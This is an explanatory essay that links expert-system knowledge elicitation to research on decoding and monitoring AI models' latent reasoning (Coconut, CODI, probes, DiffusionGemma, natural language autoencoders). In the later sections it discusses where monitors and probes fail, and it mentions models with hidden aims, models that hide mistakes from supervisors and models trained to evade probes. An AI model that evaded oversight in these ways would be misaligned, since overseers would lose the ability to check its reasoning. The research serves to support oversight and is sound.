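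Nicholson's other criticisms are harder to answer. Michalski and Chilausky described their interviews only as "conference with the experts", so we can't tell whether better questioning would have produced better rules. They reported that developing the disease descriptions took about 20 hours, but not how many people did the work. Nicholson also complains that such comparisons count only part of the work that goes into induction. Before AQ11 could learn, someone had to choose the 35 features and diagnose hundreds of plants. Choosing the features takes expertise too, because a program can't discover that leaf spots matter if nobody has recorded them.

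Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham later tried to reproduce some of the scores from an archived copy of the data and couldn't, even for simple rules. Her notes, which Bloedorn (1992) forwarded in *Soybean data explanation*, suggest that the archived file differed from the original. In 144 cases it described the plant's stem as both normal and lodged (fallen over), probably because someone had reversed "yes" and "no". Correcting this and other contradictions hardly changed her results, so the original scores remain unconfirmed. The figure for induction is at least believable, since the record of the *Large Soybean Database* (1988) mentions a later learning program that reached 97.1%.

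Edwards also noticed that the two rules for phyllosticta leaf spot contradicted each other. The pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, and the induced rule required normal or low. In the archived test file, four of the ten plants with the disease had grown in low rainfall and none in high. In another file from Michalski's group, eight of 17 had grown in high rainfall and none in low. An induced rule can therefore reflect an accident of the sample, and anyone who read it as an account of how pathologists think would be misled.

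Overseers could apply the same approach to a model that reasons in hidden states by collecting thousands of its decisions and deriving readable rules from them that predict what it will decide. The soybean results suggest such rules could be very accurate on ordinary cases. They would be least reliable on the kinds of cases missing from the sample, which probably include serious misbehaviour.

### The Garvan thyroid system

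An expert system in daily use keeps receiving cases its builders didn't anticipate. GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney in the mid-1980s. It wrote comments on thyroid tests for the doctors who had ordered them. Two of the hormones involved are T4, which the thyroid gland makes, and TSH, which the pituitary gland releases to stimulate the thyroid. A high TSH usually means that the thyroid isn't producing enough.

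Experts accepted about 96% of the system's comments at first and 99.7% after about four years. By then the rule base had roughly doubled, so the last few percentage points took about as many rules as the first 96%. *Ripple down rules* (Compton, Edwards and colleagues, 1992) observes that medical expert systems seemed to have been most successful with laboratory data, but that acquiring and maintaining the knowledge was a major problem even there.

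Paul Compton, who worked on the system, and Bob Jansen concluded in 1990 that the trouble arose because engineers misunderstood what experts were telling them. In their view, experts justify their conclusions in ways that depend on the context, but never explain how they reached them.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient with an underactive thyroid. If a colleague thinks the thyroid is normal, the doctor will probably point to the high TSH. If the colleague agrees with the diagnosis but considers the problem mild, the doctor is more likely to point to the low T4. Both reasons are good, but each answers a particular doubt, and neither necessarily describes how the doctor reached the diagnosis. If an engineer turns either reason into a general rule, the rule will give wrong answers for other patients, and correcting it may break answers that used to be right.

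"Never" is too strong. Ericsson and Simon gave good evidence that people can report thoughts they are attending to, and Subject 3's remarks about DONALD + GERALD were not all justifications. But an experienced pathologist who reads familiar test results at a glance may have no intermediate steps to report. And according to *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, experts' answers become rather speculative when the data fall outside their experience. Asking them in advance about every possible combination of results would therefore produce many poor rules, most of them for combinations that never occur.

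### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's solution was to ask the expert for a reason only when the system made a mistake, and to use that reason only in the same context. They called the method ripple-down rules. An invented example starts with one rule and the patient who prompted it.

- **Rule 1.** If TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. *Patient A had high TSH and low T4.*
  - **Rule 2.** Except if T4 is normal, report a mildly underactive thyroid and suggest a repeat test. *Patient B had high TSH and normal T4.*
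    - **Rule 3.** Except if the patient takes thyroxine tablets, suggest checking the dose and whether the patient is missing tablets. *Patient C had the same results as B but was taking thyroxine.*

When patient B's results arrived, the system had only Rule 1 and reported an underactive thyroid. The expert disagreed, so the software listed the differences between B and A, the patient stored with Rule 1, and asked which ones mattered. The expert chose the normal T4, and the software added Rule 2 as an exception to Rule 1. Patient C led to Rule 3 in the same way, through a comparison with B.

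To interpret a new case, the program starts at the top. Whenever a rule applies, it checks that rule's exceptions, and it reports the conclusion of the last rule that applied. The expert doesn't have to know how the rules fit together, because the software places each new one. A correction can't affect patients who never reached the rule it corrects. It also can't change the stored patient's diagnosis, because the expert must choose something that distinguishes the new patient from the stored one. But it can wrongly change the conclusion for other patients who ended at the same rule, and the expert then has to add another exception.

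The method also makes the expert repeat work. Suppose patient D has high TSH and low T4 and takes thyroxine. Rule 1 applies but Rule 2 doesn't, so the program never reaches Rule 3 and reports an underactive thyroid without mentioning the thyroxine. The expert has to add a second rule about thyroxine directly under Rule 1, whereas a person who understood why thyroxine matters would have needed to be told only once.

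Even so, the method worked well enough for a hospital laboratory to rely on it. In the early 1990s, PEIRS, a ripple-down system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, generated comments on many kinds of chemical pathology results. A pathologist maintained it without a knowledge engineer and added about 2,000 rules over roughly four years. Each rule took a few minutes, so at three minutes a rule the total would be 100 hours. Jackson estimated that interviews produced two to five rules a day, but his rules were probably more general than ripple-down exceptions, so the time saved is probably less than these figures suggest.

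PEIRS had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same pathologist would have done with another method. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* called for an experiment to assess how effective ripple-down rules and similar tools were. (Situated cognition is the theory, close to Compton and Jansen's view, that people construct knowledge to fit each situation instead of retrieving it ready-made.)

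Asking a model why it decided two cases differently helps overseers too, because they can test the answer. If the model's stated reason for treating two loan applicants differently is that one had a shorter employment history, an overseer can change that detail and see whether the decision changes.

### Comparing ways to question experts

Most engineers still had to question experts, since many fields have no stock of past cases. Researchers in Nottingham ran a series of experiments to test which techniques worked best. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, protocol analysis, card sorts and laddered grids, using eight experts on flint tools and eight on pottery.

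Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* illustrates these techniques with geologists. In the structured interview, the engineer asks a fixed set of questions, such as when a rule applies, what would happen if a condition were different, and "Why would you do that?" Petitmengin's interviewers avoided "why" questions, but an engineer building an expert system wants justifications because they can become rules. For example, a geologist explained that coarse crystals meant the rock had cooled slowly deep underground, which gave the engineer a rule about where rocks form.

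In a card sort, the expert repeatedly sorts cards into piles, using a different principle each time. One geologist sorted the names of 18 rocks seven times, by properties such as grain size, colour and density. Together, the sorts gave 15 of the rocks a unique description, but dunite, lherzolite and peridotite went into the same pile every time, so the geologist would have needed at least one more principle to tell them apart.

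In a laddered grid, the engineer and the expert draw a diagram of the subject together. The engineer asks for examples of a category, and asks what they have in common and how to tell them apart.

Nicholson tested a related technique, the repertory grid. The expert considers three items at a time, says how two are alike and differ from the third, and then rates every item on that quality. Nicholson's volunteers also used a simpler method, in which they listed the categories and features they considered relevant and gave typical examples. A learning program turned both sets of answers into rules.

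| Technique | Main result |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | More efficient than protocol analysis |
| Protocol analysis | Captured a lot of knowledge in the end, but was the least efficient of the four that Burton and colleagues compared |
| Card sort | Produced as much knowledge as interviews and protocols, and sometimes more |
| Laddered grid | More efficient than protocol analysis |
| Repertory grid | As accurate as giving examples, but took experts more effort |

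Efficiency here means how much usable knowledge a technique produces for the time and effort it takes. The poor result for protocol analysis doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, who wanted to know whether people's reports were accurate. A transcript can accurately record how someone solved one problem and still contain few general rules.

Experts tend to distrust card sorts and may feel they are doing badly at them. Shadbolt says an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value, citing an earlier experiment on lighting for industrial inspection that Schweickert, Burton and colleagues describe in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*.

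Different techniques can also produce conflicting answers. In Shadbolt's examples, dacite is medium-grained in the laddered grid but fine-grained in the card sort. Whether or not the same geologist gave both answers, an engineer who used only one technique would not have noticed the conflict.

These experiments were small, and Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) openly discuss their weaknesses in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. Some patterns differed between flint and pottery. Burton and colleagues found that showing experts the rules extracted from their answers affected how much more they produced, but there was no effect in a later experiment with three times as many people. There was often no agreed body of correct knowledge to compare the results with, because the best available experts were already taking part.

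A more serious problem emerged when Burton and colleagues, as a control, put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same kind of questioning. Those people produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers had matched other people's explanations without seeing what those people saw. Sensible-looking rules are therefore weak evidence of expertise, and engineers need to test them on real cases.

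Testing the rules shows whether they work, but not whether the expert uses them. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that counting the items in a knowledge base does not show whether they amount to a model of the expert's thinking. Measuring that would need a more complex test.

### Building the argument after the answer

Designers of expert system explanations also have to choose between recording how a program reached a conclusion and giving a good reason for it. MYCIN's explanations recorded the rules it had applied. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that such explanations suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it, because they are little more than a trace of detailed steps.

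Their alternative treats explanation as a separate problem. One program reaches a conclusion, and another process uses its own knowledge to build an argument that connects the facts of the case to that conclusion. The argument doesn't have to follow the route the first program took.

For MYCIN's tetracycline rule, a reconstructive explainer could usefully add the missing reason, that the drug stains growing teeth, even though MYCIN never used that reason. A doctor would learn more about the medicine from this explanation but less about what the program did.

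An overseer can check such an argument without knowing where it came from. If the facts are right and the conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is sound. But most advice can't be proved this way, and an accurate argument can still leave out something important. Suppose a program recommends the more expensive of two equally good drugs because it learned from the records of hospitals that rarely used the cheaper one. An explainer could make a truthful medical case for the expensive drug, and an overseer who checked every sentence would find no error but still wouldn't know what the program was likely to recommend next time.

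Engineers could limit the explainer to facts that the first program actually used. That would make the argument a better guide to the program's reasoning, but the explainer could no longer mention the teeth. Overseers can also test the explainer by giving it conclusions they know to be wrong. If it argues for those just as convincingly, they should give little weight to how convincing its arguments are.

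For many purposes, a sound argument and a good record of results are enough. A farmer needs the right diagnosis for a soybean plant, and a doctor reading a thyroid report needs a comment that a pathologist would defend. Induced rules and ripple-down rules met those needs without recovering how any expert reached a judgement. But an overseer who suspects a model of having a hidden aim needs to know how the model reached its answers. With a model, the overseer can also try to decode the hidden states directly.

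## Coconut and CODI: decoding the hidden steps of small models

Much of the work on decoding latent reasoning has used Coconut and CODI, two designs in which a model feeds hidden states back to itself as continuous thoughts. Researchers built both by training an ordinary language model on written solutions and then removing the written steps. They therefore know roughly which steps to look for, but overseers of a future model might not.

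### Replacing written steps one stage at a time

Coconut comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Consider one of the GSM8K maths problems they used. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend? The written solution has three steps:

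- 10 × 3 = 30
- 5 × 8 = 40
- 30 + 40 = 70

For a problem of this length, the training goes as follows:

- The model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
- Two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other two steps and the answer.
- Two more thoughts replace the second step.
- Two more replace the third, so the model now goes from six thoughts straight to the answer.

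A final stage removes any written reasoning still left in longer problems. At every stage, training scores the model only on the remaining text, so the first two thoughts don't have to represent the number 30, as long as they help the model produce the text that follows.

Coconut solved 34.1% of the GSM8K problems. The same model solved 16.5% when it was trained to answer without working and 42.9% when it wrote its steps out. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and used six latent thoughts from the start, it solved only 14.4%, so it evidently needed the written steps to learn how to use its latent thoughts.

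The results were more striking on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every yumpus is a terpus"). Coconut solved 97.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for the model that wrote its reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggested that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, letting the model explore many paths in parallel. In one puzzle, they made the model continue in words after its first thought, and the most likely next category was "lempus", at 33%. After the second thought, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 87%. If Coconut searches like this, an overseer couldn't describe its reasoning as a single series of written steps.

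### A teacher and a student in one model

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, got rid of the stages. Their model practises each problem in two ways. As the teacher it writes out the solution, and as the student it uses six continuous thoughts. Both end with "The answer is:" and the answer. Training reduces the sum

α × teacher's error + β × student's error + γ × gap at the colon,

where α, β and γ are weights that the researchers choose. The gap is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, taken over all the layers. Only the student changes to close it. The researchers chose the colon because the teacher's hidden state there, just before the answer, draws on everything the teacher has written.

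CODI leaves the last written step out of the teacher's solution. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its hidden state at the colon before the answer would contain little about the reasoning. Keeping the step lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, almost matching the 44.1% for written reasoning, and was about 2.7 times as fast. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning. CODI's training does even less than Coconut's to make latent thoughts resemble written steps, because it compares the student with the teacher only at the end of their reasoning.

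### Two ways to read a hidden state

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, treats a hidden state as if the model were about to turn it into a token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, u, which the model uses to calculate how well the token fits the hidden state h:

score = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (2, 1). If the token "30" had the list (3, 1), it would score 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If "plus" had the list (−1, 2), it would score 0. The researcher ranks the tokens by score and reads the top few. This method suits Coconut and CODI because their thoughts come from the model's last layer, where an ordinary model would do the same calculation to choose its next token. The method can't show an idea that takes several tokens to express, or anything the model represents in a way that doesn't correspond to tokens in its vocabulary.

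A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, chosen in advance, in a model's hidden states. To detect whether a model is following a hint, for example, a researcher trains the probe on hidden states from runs in which the model followed the hint and runs in which it didn't. A probe can detect information that doesn't correspond to any word. But it needs labelled examples, and its success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

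Shen and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to problems that CODI had solved correctly. They checked whether the written solution's intermediate results appeared among each thought's top five tokens. The results matched 97.1% of the time on problems with one intermediate step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

Shen and colleagues also trained a new GPT-2 to write out only the numbers they had decoded, such as "20, 7, 27", before its answer. It solved 34.0% of the problems, compared with CODI's 43.7%. Adding the decoded operators raised this only to 35.7%. They conclude that CODI learns more than the decoded results. That seems likely, although the new model might have done worse for other reasons, such as the odd format of its training text.

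### Thoughts that the model doesn't need

Decoding a thought is of little use if the thought makes no difference to the answer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) therefore first checked whether a model still gave the same answer when they inserted the marker that ends its reasoning after zero, one, two or more of the usual six thoughts. For comparison, they removed whole steps from the reasoning of models that reason in writing. The table shows the average share of the reasoning that a model needed before its answer stopped changing.

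| Test and base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer without continuous thoughts as with them. Their advantage over written reasoning seems to have come from training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single GPT-2 model to answer in three ways, using the same examples for each. It solved 94.2% of the ProsQA puzzles with continuous thoughts, 94.2% without them and 88.2% with written reasoning.

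Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the category that gets most of the probability after the first thought is usually the model's final answer, which counts against the idea that Coconut searches many paths in parallel. Hao and colleagues' own earlier results also count against it. A version of Coconut with fixed placeholder tokens instead of continuous thoughts scored 96.6% on ProsQA, almost the same as standard Coconut.

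Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought for its position, which removed anything specific to the problem. Accuracy fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 percentage points on the maths problems in GSM8K but hardly changed on the logic puzzles. They used only the maths problems in the rest of the study.

### 30, 40 and 70

Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected Coconut's hidden states for Carmen's puzzles onto the vocabulary. There are seven states to read, because the model feeds back six and then produces one more before it returns to text. Setting aside formatting symbols, these were the likeliest tokens at five of the positions:

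| Hidden state | Likeliest numbers | Part of the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | Numbers to multiply |
| 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | Numbers to multiply |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 |

The third state decoded mostly to punctuation and stray words. In the sixth, 30 ranked second, just before the model would have needed it for the final sum. Someone could probably have worked out the written solution from this table without ever having seen it.

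Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to check more than a thousand problems by working backwards from the answer. It looks for each number in the final step among the top ten tokens at earlier positions, then for the numbers that produced those, and so on. Most problems had several known solutions, and finding any complete one counted as a success.

The program found a solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers had it search for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time, so the top ten tokens don't contain so many numbers that any solution would match.

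The high figures depend on a generous rule that lets the program take a number from the question if it can't find it in a hidden state. Without this rule, Coconut on GPT-2 drops from 93% to 65%, and the other three models drop from 65–71% to 8–17%. Those three mostly keep the results of their calculations in their thoughts, not the numbers that went into them. The rule seems reasonable, since an overseer can read the question too.

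A bigger worry is that the program found a smaller share of longer solutions. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%.

The program also did worse when the model was wrong, finding a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of those cases. But the decoded numbers can still reveal a mistake. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She must have started with $60, but Coconut answered 140. Its hidden states decoded to 40, then 100, then 140, so it had apparently added the $40 to the total instead of subtracting it. An overseer who saw only the answer would have to guess how the model reached it.

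### Changing a number in the question

An overseer usually won't have a correct solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method proposes possible steps and tests them by changing the question. In their example, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One of CODI's hidden states decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5, but also from 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers changed one number at a time and decoded the same hidden state again:

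| Change to the question | 22 − 5 would become | 5 + 22 − 10 would become | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 to 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 to 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The decoded number matches 22 − 5 every time. The method then confirms 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 in the same way and joins the steps into a solution.

When each step had to pass one of three such tests, the method produced a confirmed solution for 93% of the questions that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, out of a set of 460 suitable problems. This fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is probably the best guide, because the wrong explanation for Ali's medals also passed one test. Confirmed solutions were up to 62 percentage points rarer when the model answered incorrectly. With Coconut, they were also up to 49 points rarer on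 the larger Llama model than on GPT-2, but CODI's results barely depended on the model.

These tests show that the decoded number depends on the question, but not that the model uses that number to reach its answer. The hidden state could instead track a calculation that the model carries out somewhere else. The decoded solution would then resemble one of Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations, which give a sound argument for an answer without showing how the program reached it.

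Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they haven't shown causal use, which would require altering the hidden state itself. They describe an earlier study by Cywiński and colleagues that did this with CODI on three-step problems and found that the model needed the intermediate results stored in its thoughts. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one narrow type of problem.

### Decoded patterns and matched controls

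Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much these readings mean. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that a simple linear map can reconstruct written reasoning steps from continuous thoughts "with high fidelity". The map uses a thought to estimate the hidden state that a model has when it finishes writing the corresponding step, so its output is not text. The researchers measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The map's estimates scored 0.61 higher than the unchanged thoughts. When the researchers projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top token was right 38% of the time, which is far better than chance but would still show a reader the wrong word more often than the right one.

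Chang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the thoughts had a fairly small influence. Removing all of them changed only 10.7% of the answers. Inserting another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, whereas inserting another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. But the thoughts could evidently steer the model, since nudging an early one towards the correct answer changed more than a fifth of the answers. The researchers call the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning process, which seems too strong given that the model usually gave the same answer without them.

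In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same patterns appear in models that don't reason this way. One of their controls went through Coconut's training stages with fixed placeholder tokens, so it never fed a hidden state back to itself. It showed the same apparent parallel search on the logic puzzles. On arithmetic, its hidden states matched the written intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

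They also write in their introduction that the patterns emerge "even in untrained models", but their results don't support that. Ordinary GPT-2 without the extra training scored near zero on both kinds of pattern. The controls that did show them had all trained on written solutions. Vocabulary projection therefore isn't finding solutions where none exist, but it can find them in a model that makes little use of them, as the accuracy figures for arithmetic show:

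| Model (all based on GPT-2) | With thoughts or placeholders | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder control | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed up | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The placeholder control had more readable hidden states than Coconut, but it lost only five points without them, while Coconut lost 28. Mixing up the training stages produced a model that did better without its latent thoughts, perhaps because it then went back to writing out its steps.

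These results agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's more than you would expect from the papers' titles. Both studies found that the models need their thoughts for arithmetic but not for logic puzzles. Aswal and colleagues also gave models a different question while restoring the hidden states from the original one. On arithmetic, restoring all of Coconut's or CODI's thoughts together brought back much of the original behaviour, so the thoughts clearly contribute to the answer. It is still uncertain whether the readable part of a thought is the part that contributes, because decoding alone can't show this.

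### A looped model that is harder to read

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reports an attempt to use short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 to decode what happens between loops in Huginn-3.5B, a model that repeats four of its layers.

The researchers projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary both directly and after running them through Huginn's own last two layers, a method they call the coda lens. After the fourth repeated layer, direct projection gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same hidden state. After the first repeated layer, direct projection instead gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". An overseer who tried only one method might mistake a readable state for gibberish.

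They then checked whether intermediate results appeared before final answers. If the model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in two steps, 6 should become likely first and 7 some loops later. Across 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer rose quickly together, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The researchers found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

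This may reflect a weak model more than a hidden process. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of 2,000 sums correctly, though each needed just two operations. It might have recalled the answers to the easy ones or done both operations at once. The researchers accept that their tools could also have missed something subtler. Huginn also never learned to replace written steps with loops, so there was less reason to expect its hidden states to follow the order of a written solution.

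### Monitoring written and latent reasoning

An overseer may not need to reconstruct a model's reasoning if a monitor can still tell that something is wrong. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well monitors could detect reliance on a hint in versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered immediately, wrote out their reasoning or used continuous thoughts.

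The hint was a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and the suggested answer was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Some models ignored hints at first, so the researchers trained all the models to use them.

The scores below are the chance that a monitor rates a case of hint-following as more suspicious than an innocent case. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Each cell gives the monitor's score on the kind of question it trained on, then its score on a different set.

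| Model and what the monitor read | Maths | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: the text | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: hidden states, with a probe | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| CODI: the answer only | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.64 |
| CODI: thoughts projected onto the vocabulary | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| CODI: hidden states, with a probe | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
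| No reasoning: hidden states, with a probe | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.88 |

On maths problems, written reasoning helped show when a model had relied on the hint, because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. The model's last calculation disagreed with its final answer 79% of the time when it had relied on the hint, compared with 4% otherwise. Projecting CODI's thoughts recovered most of this advantage. Written reasoning was much less useful on general questions, because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option. CODI's projected thoughts were mostly unreadable on these questions.

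Ferreira and colleagues also tested SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI with an extra decoder that learns to turn each thought back into the written step it replaced. The decoder didn't help. On general questions, it turned every thought into an uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their figures support this for hints, but it may not hold for much else, because a model that did no intermediate reasoning (the last row of the table) was as easy to monitor with a probe as any of the others. The probes in these comparisons read the hidden states at the answer, where the signs of hint-following were strong, so the test never depended much on access to the reasoning. Following a hint also takes almost no reasoning, as in Anthropic's experiments.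 Sabotaging software would take planning, and an overseer would want to find the plan before the model finished working it out.

The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples of exactly the behaviour they had to detect. Overseers often lack such examples, and cannot have them for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. On unfamiliar general questions, the probe's score for CODI fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and for SIM-CoT it fell to 0.53, little better than guessing.

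### DiffusionGemma's readable bottleneck

The most reassuring result comes from a much larger model, DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind based on the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. It starts with a passage of random tokens and revises the whole passage up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that people can't read directly.

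*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's opaque serial depth under two assumptions. If those lists are unreadable, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that figure. Nearly all of the apparent loss of transparency therefore depends on whether the lists can be read.

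Each list is a weighted average of the vectors that stand for tokens:

list = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Here e₁ is the vector for the first token in the vocabulary and p₁ is the probability that the model gives it. In principle, tiny differences among thousands of improbable tokens could carry hidden information. To remove those differences, the researchers kept the probabilities above 3% and made all the others equal. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science.

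This is stronger evidence than a successful decoding, because a model whose thoughts are decoded, as with Coconut, still has its whole hidden state, including whatever the researcher can't read. Here the researchers removed most of the unread part, and the model worked without it.

They also checked whether the remaining tokens made sense. In answers to 800 real users' prompts, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold were the final token for that position, a token from a nearby position, or similar to one of these. This was true even in the first few revisions. The model mostly passed on guesses about its own text. Keeping each position's eight most likely tokens also preserved performance, but in later revisions many of those were unrelated to the text. These unrelated tokens were probably noise, though the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried information.

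DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly on OpenAI's monitorability tests, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less. One likely reason is that DiffusionGemma splits a long answer across many canvases and completes each one before starting the next, so its reasoning from one canvas to the next is ordinary written reasoning.

The order of the text in a canvas can mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put its answer before its reasoning. By the fourth revision, it had written 9. Over the next few revisions, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the 9 to the correct answer, 8. The model had used the reasoning to correct its answer, though the finished text looks as if the reasoning was added afterwards to justify it.

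Sometimes a necessary step disappears from the final text. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a series of numbers in which each depends on earlier ones, with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and only then replaced it. The 3 appears in the intermediate drafts but not in the final text, so an overseer who wants a full record would have to store the drafts too.

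Engels and colleagues warn against assuming that other latent models will be as readable as DiffusionGemma, whose design pulls the information it passes on towards the vectors for real tokens. A different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only results, could produce a much more opaque model.

### Latent reasoning learned from the start

Coconut and CODI learned latent reasoning by imitating written arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that their hidden steps resemble it. Hao and colleagues want to extend latent reasoning to pretraining, where a model would learn it from the beginning. Such a model would still have to produce text, so some of its hidden states would probably correspond to words, but its intermediate steps would be much less likely to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that vocabulary projection may not work on such a model.

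A little direct evidence supports this concern. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that models that learn latent reasoning from scratch search several paths in parallel on ProsQA, while models converted from ordinary language models don't. Parallel search, which failed as an explanation of Coconut, may therefore describe the models that would worry overseers most. If so, a decoded thought would be a mixture of possibilities that no single written solution would describe. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the original demonstration used a model with only two layers, so it may not hold for larger ones.

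The effect of model size is harder to judge. Most of the detailed decoding used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, or a Llama model with 1 billion. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes versions of both Coconut and CODI with 4 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues went up to 8 billion, so the designs work in somewhat larger models. But Coconut became much less readable between GPT-2 and Llama, while CODI didn't, so the training method may matter more than size. The length of the reasoning is probably a more serious obstacle, because recovery fell steeply between two steps and five, and a model working on a real task might take thousands.

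The methods also depend on arithmetic. To test the steps in Ali's problem, the researchers needed a short list of possible operations, results that fit in one token, and starting numbers they could change in the question. A decision to hide a mistake from a supervisor has none of these. The decoders also did worst when the model was wrong. If misbehaviour differs from the training solutions as much as those wrong answers did, it will also be harder to decode than ordinary work.

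Probes should be less affected by the change, since they don't need hidden states to resemble words. They would still need labelled examples, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that nobody knows which probes would keep working if training pushed the model to evade them. Experiments that alter or remove hidden states would still work, because they don't depend on the model having learned from text. An overseer could use them to find out which states mattered to a decision, but not what those states meant.

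The test that Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma may be the most useful thing to carry over from these studies. A developer could force a new model's hidden steps through a few readable tokens and measure how much ability it loses. A small loss would suggest that overseers could read most of what the model needs, as long as the tokens made sense. If the loss were large, they would need a tool that can describe hidden states that a few words can't capture.

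## Natural language autoencoders: translating hidden states into sentences

Vocabulary projection turns a hidden state into a list of likely words, but an idea like "this user's first language is probably Russian" takes a sentence to express. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are designed to translate hidden states into such sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and tested it on three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

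An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses something and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is English text. One model, the activation verbaliser, receives a hidden state and describes it in words. Another model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, explains that the method needs both models because nobody knows what a hidden state encodes. Researchers therefore can't mark a description right or wrong, but they can measure how closely the rebuilt hidden state matches the original.

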